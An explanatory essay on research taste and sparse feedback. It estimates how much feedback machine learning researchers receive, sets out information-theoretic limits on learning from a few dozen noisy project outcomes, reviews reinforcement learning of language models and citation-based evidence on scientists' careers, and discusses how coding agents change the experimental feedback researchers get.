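# Sparse Feedback in Human Research Careers and Whether Research Skill Can Be Learned from Little Reward

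## What is research taste, and why does it matter how people learn it?

Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended decisions in research, from choosing a problem to knowing when to abandon it. Suppose a machine learning researcher has spent three months on a new method for training language models. It slightly outperforms the standard method on small models, but the gain disappears on larger ones. The code may contain a bug, the settings may be wrong for the larger size, or the idea may not work. The researcher has to decide whether to spend another month on the method or move on to the next project, and no rule determines which is right. A researcher with good taste makes such decisions correctly more often than a colleague who is just as good at mathematics and programming but has worse taste.

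Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of several landmark deep learning papers and co-founder of the AI company SSI, described the same dilemma to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A researcher who always trusts the data will sometimes drop a correct idea because of a bug. Sutskever keeps going through contrary results because of a "top-down belief" that something of the kind has to work. *Two rules for good research taste*, an essay by a machine learning researcher, also treats deciding when to give up on an approach as an everyday part of taste, along with deciding what to measure and how to think about a subproblem.

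Deciding whether to drop the stalled project takes strategic taste, the part of research taste that concerns which problems and directions to pursue. Months or years can pass before anyone knows if the decision was right. Tactical taste concerns which experiment to run next and how to read its result, and feedback on those choices often comes within hours or days. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts fixed research problems and had them propose experiments for an AI coding agent to run. The strongest of them showed good tactical taste by using their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and later discarding any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The same check would show whether the stalled project's small gain on small models was ever real.

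Definitions of research taste vary. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, includes choosing research directions as well as selecting and interpreting experiments. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) limits the term to judging and proposing ideas with potential long-term impact, which is close to strategic taste alone. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes the choice of what to read, while *TastyBench* starts from a broad definition and then concentrates on selecting experiments. These differences matter because a learner can be good at one part and poor at another. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

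How people learn this judgement has become a point of debate about AI. A researcher who completes two or three projects a year will have seen only twenty or thirty project outcomes after a decade. A project outcome here means a project's eventual success or failure, such as its acceptance, adoption or citations. If so few outcomes are enough to teach strategic taste, a machine might be able to learn it from equally few. But if people are learning from something else, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what a machine would need.

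### Learning from reward

A reward is a score for how well an attempt went. In *Watch a Brain Learn*, Bhatia and Banerjee (2026) show how a learner can improve from rewards alone. Their simulated creature has four neurons, two for eyes and two for flippers, and three adjustable numbers that determine how it swims. Before each trial, the numbers change a little at random. If the creature then steers towards a light better than it did on earlier trials, it gets a reward, and its numbers shift in the direction of the random change. Training a system by rewarding its successful attempts is called reinforcement learning.

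AI companies train language models in the same way on much longer tasks. As Sutskever explained to Patel, the model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution and receives a grade. That grade then becomes the training signal for every step, good or bad. A reward that arrives this rarely, usually once at the end of a long series of actions, is called sparse. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information (the answer to a single yes-or-no question), however long the attempt was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on the longest chains of reasoning, models may gain less than one bit for every 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, they generate. A research project looks similar in this respect, because a researcher spends a year deciding which experiments to run and how to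 interpret them, then receives one acceptance or rejection.

A dense signal is frequent information about individual steps, whatever its source. Sutskever's example is losing a piece in chess, where the player knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game. A supervisor's comment on this week's plan gives a researcher the same kind of signal.

Priors and sample efficiency are easy to confuse in practice. A prior is what a learner brings to a task before any feedback on it, whether inherited, learned earlier or built in. Sample efficiency is how much the learner improves for each example or outcome it sees. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with working eyesight and years of watching traffic, so the ten hours don't by themselves show high sample efficiency. It is hard to design a test that removes the effect of priors. A commenter on *Dissolving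 the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that human priors distort even benchmarks meant to measure sample efficiency on abstract problems.

Language models also have priors before reinforcement learning begins. In pre-training, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict very large amounts of text, including a great deal of writing by and about researchers. This gives them some idea of what a sensible experiment looks like. A comparison between a model and an experienced person is therefore between two learners with prior knowledge, though of quite different kinds.

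### The argument from the human case

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People acquire research taste in the course of their careers.
2. While they acquire it, they see the outcomes of only a few dozen projects of their own.
3. So a learner can acquire research taste from about that much reward.
4. So a machine could learn it from as little.

The first two steps are factual claims that we can check against research on scientists' careers. The third step also assumes that researchers learned their judgement from the outcomes of their projects. A researcher could see thirty projects succeed or fail, learn almost nothing from the results, and still pick up excellent judgement from a good supervisor. The fourth step further assumes that a machine can have whatever else the person brought to those projects.

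The argument is also much more interesting for strategic taste than for tactical taste. Someone who runs several experiments a week gets hundreds of results a year, many of them within a day of the decision that produced them, so we would expect them to get better at choosing experiments. People see the outcomes of so few projects that, if they do get better at choosing them, the improvement needs explaining.

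There are four main candidates.

People may learn very efficiently from outcomes. A researcher might learn from one failed project what an AI system would need hundreds of failures to learn. This could be partly because people are better at credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions caused the failure instead of blaming all of them. If so, the third step of the argument is sound, and AI developers are missing a better way of learning. Sutskever leans toward this explanation for skills such as mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

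Or perhaps project outcomes are only a small part of what researchers learn from. They also hear objections from colleagues, watch other people's projects fail, read papers and get partial results. As they work, they keep a sense of how well the project is going. In machine learning terms, this is a value function, a learner's estimate, partway through a task, of how well it will turn out. The commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that people can seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their specific mistakes. If researchers learn mostly from these signals, counting only the few dozen outcomes greatly understates the feedback they get, and a machine given only the outcomes would have to learn research skill in a way no human has.

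Strong priors could also explain much of how people learn research taste from so little feedback. A new doctoral student has two decades of schooling and practical problem-solving behind them, plus whatever curiosity and capacity for learning they inherited. Thirty outcomes might then be enough because they only adjust a judgement that was mostly in place. A language model has no childhood, but it has been trained on far more papers than any student has read, and it is unclear whether a childhood or that training is better preparation for choosing a research project.

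Researchers may have less learned taste than people assume. A researcher with a run of successes may have been lucky, or may have had a rich laboratory, able students, or a talent for carrying out projects rather than choosing them. Researchers' own recollections cannot settle this. *Two rules for good research taste* describes how its author, as a young apprentice, was drawn to methods with barely understandable mathematics, believing that mastering them would reveal truths few others could reach. This is a plausible example of taste changing with experience, but a change in someone's preferences is not evidence that the later ones lead to successful research more often.

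All four explanations can be partly true, but they predict different patterns. If people learn efficiently from outcomes, researchers should choose better as they finish more projects, even when they work in isolation. If the other signals matter most, researchers with good mentors and busy colleagues should come to choose better than isolated researchers who have completed as many projects. If people start with strong priors, newcomers should already choose well and improve only modestly. Luck, resources and execution should account for most good track records if there is little learned taste.

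### Possible, possible with current methods, and soon

People who find the argument convincing draw at least three conclusions from it, often without separating them.

The weakest claim is that learning research taste from so little reward is possible in principle. Humans are physical systems, so if they do it, some physical mechanism makes it possible. Sutskever makes this point about human learning in general, calling it "a proof that it can be done", though he adds that human neurons may do more computation than we think. But if mentors and priors supply most of the judgement, the human case shows only that a learner with mentors and the right priors can learn research taste from a few dozen outcomes.

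A stronger conclusion is that current training methods, meaning pre-training followed by reinforcement learning, can do it. The existence of human researchers is very weak evidence for that, because people may learn in a way that has nothing in common with these methods. Training experiments are more relevant, but opinions differ on how much they have achieved. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists taste among the intangibles "that we don't really know how to train for". However, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports that a model trained on feedback from the scientific community beat strong language models at judging research, and that its judgement carried over to papers from later years and to unseen fields. This is evidence that a machine can acquire part of strategic taste, but not that it can do so from sparse reward, since the feedback of a whole community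 is a far richer signal than the results of one researcher's own projects.

A third claim is that it will happen soon, which could be true or false regardless of the other two. Sutskever, who thinks human-like learning can be built, gave "5 to 20" years for a system that learns as well as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, thinks data efficiency is one of the more plausible limits of current AI, but suggests that learning from a fleet of deployed agents might make up for it. A machine that needs a thousand times as many outcomes as a person may still get them if it can run or observe a thousand times as many projects.

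In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the fastest routes to superintelligence usually depend on improvements in research taste alone making each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement from their own tests into that model, in what they call a naive extrapolation, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is deliberately conservative and leaves out superhuman taste, but its median forecast still has AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. The dispute over taste therefore matters more for how fast AI progresses than for whether automation happens.

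## How much feedback does a machine learning researcher actually receive?

People who say that researchers learn taste from a few dozen outcomes rarely show where the number comes from. One way to check it is to follow a single researcher through a doctorate and a first job, and add up everything that gave them information about how good their decisions were. Published figures cover some of this, and the rest is filled in below with rough estimates.

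### Projects and papers

Most data on papers per doctorate come from fields other than machine learning. In Quebec between 2000 and 2007, only 40% of doctoral students in the natural sciences and engineering contributed to at least one paper during their doctorate, according to *On the shoulders of students?* (2011). In an astronomy survey, *What PhD students really want* (2010), students aimed for 3.1 papers on average, while staff expected 2.2.

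Machine learning students probably publish more, since their field's main outlets are conferences that take short papers several times a year. A reasonable estimate is four to eight papers in a five-year doctorate, about half of them as lead author. Students choose fewer projects for themselves than this count suggests, because a supervisor often picks the first one and a co-author who joins a project halfway through had no say in whether to start it.

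### How long the verdict takes

An idea takes perhaps nine months to become a submitted paper, though this varies a lot. NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine learning conferences, then take about four months to accept or reject it. After a rejection, authors usually revise the paper and send it to the next conference, which adds at least four more months.

The decision reflects a few reviewers' opinions and a good deal of chance. It takes longer to find out whether anyone uses the work. Citations start early in this field. Microsoft found that NeurIPS papers from 2016 cited 2,033 papers published in 2015 and 1,392 published in 2014. But a few famous papers may account for many of those citations, and the totals don't show when a single paper's citation count becomes a good guide to its influence. If that takes two years from acceptance, which is a guess, a researcher waits about three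 years after choosing a project to get useful feedback on the choice.

Researchers at AI companies may get feedback sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the goal of much AI research as integrating an improvement into one of the company's core models. Whether an idea gets into the next big training run is also a project outcome, and researchers could learn it within months.

### Experiments and failed runs

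Papers rarely disclose how many experiments went into them. *Show Your Work* (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% reported how many combinations of training settings had been tried. The best evidence comes from a few unusually open projects and from the logs of shared computers.

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), an image-generation paper from one of the open projects, lists more than 1,500 training runs. The team did 233 before deciding to start the project and 1,207 while exploring it, and these two stages used nearly three quarters of the computing time. An earlier image-generation paper, *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), reports its project's electricity use, which was enough to train the main network almost 200 times. About half went to early exploration and forming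 ideas.

The number of runs can also overstate how much feedback people get. *How to Train Neural Field Representations* (2023) needed around 30,000 experiments. In the first phase, each experiment took between a few minutes and a few hours, and a search program used the earlier results to pick the next settings. Probably nobody read all 30,000 results one by one, and the program made many of the choices that a person might have learned from.

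Computer logs have the same weakness, but they cover many more people. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that 150 users of a university cluster submitted 7,399 jobs in ten days, or about 49 each. At that pace, one user would submit more than 12,000 in seven years. But chemists and chemical engineers submitted two thirds of the 7,399 jobs, and computer scientists submitted only 306.

In *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that does mostly deep learning. Over six months, its staff ran 1.58 million jobs on GPUs, the chips that train neural networks. That is about 15,000 jobs for each of the 105 allocations the company gave to its research and product groups. If 30 people shared each allocation (a guess), each person ran about 1,000 jobs a year. The average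 job took less than two hours. Hu and colleagues note that users typically try several configurations and use early results to decide which to stop, so they often get feedback before a job finishes.

*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years and 1.4 million jobs, about a quarter of which did not succeed. GPU errors caused only around 1% of those failures. Most of the rest presumably came from bugs, bad settings and time limits, which users had to resolve themselves.

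### A ledger for one researcher

An imaginary machine learning researcher spends five years on a doctorate and two in a first job, working 46 weeks a year. In that time they work on 15 projects, abandon three and submit papers from the other 12. All the counts below are estimates, and a real researcher's could easily be half or twice as large.

| Type of feedback | Count in seven years | Typical delay | What it is informative about |
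|---|---|---|---|
| Project outcomes | 15 | About a year to a decision, three years to informative citations | Whether the project was a good choice, mixed with execution and luck |
| Review reports | 70 | Two to four months after submission | Clarity, missing experiments, what the field regards as new |
| Conversations with a supervisor or manager | 300 | A week or less | What a more experienced person expects to work |
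| Papers read closely | 1,000 | None for the reader, though the work is months or years old | What worked for other people, with most failures missing |
| Debugging episodes | 1,000 | Minutes to days | Whether the code does what the researcher intended |
| Experiment results examined | 3,000 | Minutes to days | Whether a particular method or explanation holds up |

The review count assumes that half the papers need a second submission and that each submission gets four reports. Conversations happen roughly weekly, and in a typical week the researcher reads three papers, fixes three bugs and examines ten results. People submit well over ten jobs a week to clusters, but many of those jobs crash or belong to automated searches.

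This person received 15 pieces of feedback in seven years by one count and more than 5,000 by another. Both counts are correct, and which one is relevant depends on the kind of learning being discussed. For tactical taste, it is the larger one, and 3,000 experiment results are plenty of practice.

For strategic taste, "a few dozen" is an overestimate at this stage of a career. If the projects start at even intervals, only about seven of the twelve papers are old enough for their citations to mean much, and the researcher may have chosen only half of those seven projects. They also never find out how the ideas they turned down would have done, and after abandoning a project they can't be sure another month wouldn't have saved it.

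The thousands of experiments do little to fill this gap, because the 200 or so results from each project are all about that one project. Another 200 would help the researcher understand why the project succeeded or failed, but would reveal very little about the projects they could have chosen instead.

Other people's projects help more. In a group of ten where everyone finishes two projects a year, a researcher who pays attention will see well over 100 of their colleagues' projects succeed or fail in seven years.

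### Short loops and long loops

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind and mentors new researchers, explains the difference between tactical and strategic taste by how quickly feedback arrives. Researchers get feedback within minutes to days when they design an experiment, debug code or interpret a plot, but feedback on their choice of a research problem or major direction can take months or years. Nanda expects people to improve much faster at the tasks with quick feedback, and tells newcomers not to worry if their strategic judgement lags behind.

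He compares developing intuition to training a neural network. Intuition starts out poorly set up and needs many varied examples, but research provides few. He recommends getting more examples, above all by asking a mentor, whose answers work like labelled training data and arrive much sooner than project results. He also recommends learning more from each example by writing down a prediction beforehand and working out afterwards why it was wrong.

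Nanda thinks that talent matters but that taste is largely learned. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, and it supports only part of the argument from the human case, because he doesn't think people learn taste from project outcomes alone. He regards doing research by yourself as a slow form of reinforcement learning, and recommends mentors and papers for that reason. If he is right, researchers learn most of their taste from sources other than the outcomes of a few dozen projects.

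### Does practice with experiments improve the choice of projects?

The shortage of strategic feedback would matter less if skill at choosing experiments carried over to choosing projects. Nanda thinks some of it does. He considers good judgement a fairly general skill, where improving one part often improves the others, partly because they all draw on the same knowledge of the field. However, he warns that research taste often transfers poorly between fields.

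Part of choosing a project is predicting whether it can be done, and experiments teach this directly. A researcher who has spent three years training unstable models knows which proposals will run into the same trouble and how long a fix is likely to take. Small experiments can also test a project before anyone commits to it. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* reports 233 early runs that affected the decision to start the project, and *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) lists 253 runs of the same kind. Each team had more than 200 quick results to inform one strategic decision.

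A pilot run can show that a method works on a small model, but not whether the project is worth doing, because it can't show that other researchers will want the method or that a rival approach won't make it pointless within a year. To learn that, a researcher has to see what happens to finished work. The AI models that Hall and Myers tested showed the same split between designing studies and picking questions, though people may be different. A direct test would compare researchers who had completed the same number of projects but run very different numbers of experiments, and see who chose better projects afterwards.

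### What coding agents have changed

Since 2025, researchers at the leading AI companies have handed much of the running of experiments to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to wider use of its coding agent, but notes that its researchers also had far more computing power.

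Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that running an experiment now takes almost no human time. It quotes an employee who says the models implement, test and evaluate people's ideas an order of magnitude faster than before. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

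None of these figures measures how many results a researcher sees. The same article reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some colleagues disagree. The companies have better data. METR's evaluators saw a good deal of internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative.

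Suppose agents let the researcher in the ledger finish a project in three months instead of nine, and start three times as many. The researcher would examine about 9,000 results in seven years, and about 23 of their papers, instead of seven, would be old enough to have informative citations. But the wait to learn whether any one choice was good would only fall from about 37 months to 31, because agents don't make reviewers decide faster or other researchers take up the work sooner. The gain could be larger for a researcher whose ideas go straight into a company's next model.

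People still mostly choose the projects. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, and the company says its staff still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Anthropic likewise says that humans have the advantage for now in choosing which problems matter. So far, agents have mainly added to the short-loop feedback that researchers already had plenty of.

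AI models may also be removing some of the feedback researchers receive. Several OpenAI teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments report falling attendance, and one has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee regrets that people miss a chance to work with a colleague each time they ask the AI model for a small favour instead. A doctoral student starting in 2026 may see many more results than one who started in 2020, but get less practice at working out why a run failed and talk less with people who could explain it.

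## How much could anyone learn from a few dozen noisy outcomes?

If a researcher had no mentor, read nothing and found out only whether each finished project succeeded or failed, we could calculate a limit on how much they could learn, however clever they were.

Here, strategic taste means a rule for predicting which projects will succeed. Such a rule might favour neglected topics over crowded ones, or projects whose pilot run worked. If each rule combined 30 independent yes-or-no choices like these, there would be 2³⁰ possible rules, or about 1.07 billion, and learning taste would mean finding the right one.

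### Yes-or-no outcomes

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For an event that happens with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

On average, a person can learn at most H(p) bits from one success or failure, because an outcome can't remove more uncertainty than there was about it beforehand. H(p) peaks at one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. Thirty such outcomes provide at most 30 bits, which is enough to single out one rule among about a billion, because each outcome can halve the list of remaining rules.

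This is a best case, because the list halves only if half of the surviving rules predicted success for that project and half predicted failure, and nobody picks projects that way. If only one project in ten succeeds, an outcome gives at most 0.47 bits on average, and thirty of them can separate about 17,000 rules. A learner who has to test rules one at a time does far worse. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post about 60 small training runs, considers the task of memorising one number out of N. A learner shown the number learns it almost at once, but one told only whether each guess is right needs a number of attempts proportional to N.

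Real outcomes are also noisy. A good project can fail because of a harsh reviewer, and a poor one can succeed because its topic is fashionable. Suppose 30% of outcomes are misleading. Someone who already knew the right rule would still have H(0.3) = 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each outcome. Since an outcome carries at most 1 bit, it can provide at most 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits about the rule. Thirty outcomes then provide at most 3.6 bits, enough to distinguish about a dozen rules.

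| Share of outcomes that mislead | Bits per outcome | Bits from 30 outcomes | Rules they can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30 | About 1.07 billion |
| 10% | 0.53 | 15.9 | About 62,000 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 8.3 | About 320 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 3.6 | About 12 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.9 | About 2 |

The 30% is illustrative because nobody has measured the true rate for research projects. At that rate, finding one rule among a billion would take at least 253 outcomes. The researcher in the ledger, who works on 15 projects in seven years, would need at least 118 years to get that many, and could use their first 15 outcomes to tell three rules apart.

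It is optimistic to expect a researcher to find the right rule among even a dozen in a real career. A researcher who starts with twelve unrelated rules and adopts the one with the best record after 30 projects will pick a wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

### Citation counts

Citations are a finer measure than success or failure, so a researcher might learn more from them. Suppose a researcher is comparing two rules for choosing projects, such as extending popular methods and working on neglected problems. They write n papers under each rule and compare the average natural logarithm of their citation counts. Taking logarithms keeps one famous paper from deciding the result.

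Learning from citations is hard because they vary a lot even among one person's papers. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues estimated the variance of log impact within a scientist's papers at about 0.93, so a paper's impact is typically a factor of 2.6 above or below its author's usual level.

With that variance, the average for each rule has a variance of 0.93/n, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 1.86/n. If the better rule multiplies citations by r, the expected difference is ln r. A common standard is that a difference should be at least two standard errors, which gives

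ln r = 2√(1.86/n), so n = 7.44/(ln r)²

If the better rule doubles citations (r = 2), the researcher needs about 16 papers under each rule. If it raises them by half (r = 1.5), they need about 45, and if it raises them by a fifth, about 224. The researcher in the ledger publishes 12 papers in seven years, so the comparison would take 19 years if the better rule doubles citations and more than 50 years if it raises them by half. Sinatra and colleagues counted citations ten years after publication, and using their measure would add another decade.

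The calculation assumes that both rules produce papers with the same spread, that luck on one paper is independent of luck on the next, and that neither the researcher's skill nor the field changes in the meantime. The variance comes from 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, and it may be different in machine learning. Part of the variance may also come from the projects those physicists chose, in which case a researcher who stuck to one rule might see less variation and need fewer papers.

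Two standard errors is also a strict standard for someone who just has to decide what to do next. If following one rule rather than another doubles citations, a researcher who writes four papers under each and goes with the better average will be right about 84% of the time. A researcher can therefore learn a big, simple lesson from outcomes fairly quickly. But that lesson answers only one yes-or-no question, and most of the choices that make up a detailed skill presumably have much smaller effects.

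The same papers could help answer several questions at once if the researcher varied their choices independently. Information theory also limits how much the researcher could learn this way. If the noise follows a normal distribution, each paper provides at most ½ log₂(1 + s²/0.93) bits, where s² is the variance in log impact that a perfect rule could predict. If a researcher with good judgement could predict differences that typically double or halve a paper's citations, each paper would provide up to 0.30 bits, and thirty papers could distinguish about 500 rules. If the predictable differences were typically a factor of 1.5, thirty papers could distinguish only about a dozen rules, similar to the number for noisy successes and failures.

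### How a strong prior replaces data

These limits apply to the best possible learner. Learning theorists also ask how many examples would guarantee success for an ordinary learner who keeps any rule that fits all the examples so far.

Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of them is always right, and projects come up at random. A rule that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of projects survives one outcome with a probability of at most 1 − ε. It survives m outcomes with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). With N rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N times that. Keeping this chance below δ requires

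m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε

The number of outcomes a learner needs to find a good rule grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. If one of the rules fits every outcome, 238 outcomes are enough to be 95% sure of choosing a rule that is wrong at most 10% of the time from a billion candidates, and 55 are enough for a dozen. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only about seven outcomes. With noise, no rule fits every outcome, so the learner has to rely on track records. For N rules, ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) outcomes are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that every track record is within ε of the rule's true success rate. For 95% confidence and a margin of ten percentage points, that is about 1,200 outcomes for a billion rules and 310 for a dozen. A learner may succeed with fewer outcomes than these formulas give.

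The formula treats all N rules as equally plausible, but a learner with a good prior doesn't. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a version for language models that takes this into account. It replaces the number of rules with C, the length in bits of the learned rule under a code that someone has fixed before training. The code acts as a prior because it gives the most plausible rules the shortest descriptions. If the model makes many attempts at each of m training problems, its true accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

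√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/2m)

below its measured accuracy. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives a sense of scale: with about 500,000 training problems and a margin of ten percentage points, the rule can be only a few kilobytes long. With 30 problems, the margin is 27 points even for a rule one bit long.

The trade between prior and data is easier to see in a Bayesian learner, who gives each rule a probability and updates it after every outcome. When two rules disagree about a project and 30% of outcomes mislead, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the rule that predicted it by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A rule that starts with probability P needs about log₂(1/P) bits of evidence to become the most probable. If the right rule starts at one in a billion, it needs 30 bits, or about 250 noisy outcomes. If it starts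 at one in ten, it needs 3.3 bits, or about 28 outcomes, which a researcher could collect in one career.

So each tenfold increase in the right rule's prior probability reduces the number of outcomes needed by about 28. The calculation is the same whether the prior comes from inheritance, school or reading. But a learner whose misguided prior gives the right rule only one chance in a trillion needs about 336 outcomes.

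### Pass-or-fail training of language models

Language models face the same limit when their training depends on a pass-or-fail reward. Each attempt gives at most H(p) bits, where p is the model's pass rate. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel used this to show why models learn so little from rewards until they succeed fairly often. An untrained model that guesses the next word from 100,000 possibilities is right once in 100,000 attempts, so an attempt gives it about 0.0002 bits on average. Seeing the correct word would give it nearly 17 bits.

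Several readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay found mistakes in its comparison. Patel had compared the information in one particular answer with an average over passes and failures, which made rewards look more informative than correct answers at high pass rates. In one reader's example, a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Learning the correct answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while learning whether a guess was right provides 0.91. This correction strengthens Patel's case. Others objected to the assumption that each tenfold rise in pass rate takes the same amount of computing. If the error rate instead falls steadily with computing, models spend much more of their training in the range where rewards are informative. Neither correction changes the limit of one bit per attempt.

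Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called this kind of training "sucking supervision through a straw" in his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He objects that it reinforces even the wrong turns in a successful attempt, and he doubts that people use reinforcement learning for intellectual work at all.

AI developers make up for the little information in each reward with a huge number of attempts. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit per attempt. One of its experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts in training, more than 170,000 times as many outcomes as a researcher gets from thirty projects.

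Even 5.3 million bits is very little compared with what pre-training provides. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that GPT-4 trained on about ten trillion tokens, each providing around three bits for most of training. Almost all the information available to a language model therefore arrives before its first reward.

Yet reinforcement learning often improves models noticeably in as few as ten training steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay, which calls itself speculative, suggests that a few rewards can be enough because every reward bears on whether the model can complete a particular task, while most of what it learns by predicting text does not. This works only because pre-training has already brought the model close to success. Learning a language from scratch, the essay says, would take far more bits than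 rewards can supply. It argues that for the same reason, older systems that started from nothing needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games that people pick up in minutes.

Ten steps is not ten outcomes, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per step, so ten of its steps would involve more than 5,000 rewards.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show how little a language model can have left to learn. They took a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes. Its score on school-level word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised the score to only 83%. They also found that larger models needed smaller changes, as we would expect if a better prior leaves less to learn.

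However, training used about 90,000 rewards to produce this 26-byte change, since the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes. The size of the change therefore doesn't show that 26 bytes of feedback would have been enough. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. The experiment is good evidence that a strong prior can leave very little to learn, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn the remainder from thirty outcomes.

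### Does a failed project teach more than one bit?

A researcher whose project fails, however, usually knows much more than the fact that it failed. They may have watched an improvement disappear on larger models, or read a reviewer's explanation of what was missing. Patel makes the same point about founders in his essay, arguing that very little of what an experienced entrepreneur knows comes from the single bit of whether their last company succeeded.

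Explanations can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner who has to find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S options at each step. It calculates how a measure of difficulty, which roughly tracks the number of attempts the learner may need, depends on the feedback. The last column applies the paper's formulas to ten steps with four options each, ignoring constant factors.

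| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Ten steps, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step was right | Sᴸ | 1,048,576 |
| Where the first mistake was | S × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 10 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

Knowing just where the first mistake was makes an otherwise hopeless search manageable. But Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the feedback isn't systematically misleading, and that the right answer is among the possibilities the learner considers. A failed research project meets these conditions only in part. Nobody marks the first bad decision, so the researcher has to infer it from the results and their knowledge of the field, and may settle on the wrong explanation. Two people with different knowledge could learn very different amounts from the same failure.

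Machines have also benefited from richer signals. Besides learning from wins and losses, the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned to imitate an improved version of its own play. One reader of Patel's essay pointed out that this kind of training provides hundreds of bits per game.

The objection is therefore right about people, but it doesn't show that sparse reward is enough, because the extra information comes from dense signals.

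The limits also apply to any learner, including one that learns much better than today's AI systems. No brain can extract more than 3.6 bits from thirty outcomes worth 0.12 bits each. If people are unusually efficient learners, their advantage must come from how much they learn from everything else that happens during a project. Bare outcomes could still teach a researcher a few broad lessons, or help them choose among a handful of approaches already favored by a strong prior, but they cannot be the main source of a detailed skill.

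## Do scientists' choices improve over their careers?

If researchers learn from project outcomes how to choose better, their later projects should be more successful than their earlier ones. Citation records make it possible to check this for thousands of scientists, although citations depend on execution and luck as well as the choice of project.

### The random-impact rule

Sinatra and colleagues also found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Their data covered 2,887 physicists with long careers and counted citations from the Physical Review journals. The same pattern, which they named the random-impact rule, held in six other disciplines, from chemistry to economics. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

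Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in their first 20 years. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers and kept the publication dates the same. The shuffled careers peaked at the same time as the real ones. The peak therefore comes from how many papers people write in those years, not from how good the papers are.

This is evidence against much improvement over a scientist's early papers. Suppose a physicist writes 50 papers, and the first ten typically get 30% fewer citations than the rest because the physicist is still learning to choose projects. Given the amount of luck Sinatra and colleagues measured, the most cited paper would be among those ten about 9% of the time instead of 20%, a gap that would have been easy to see.

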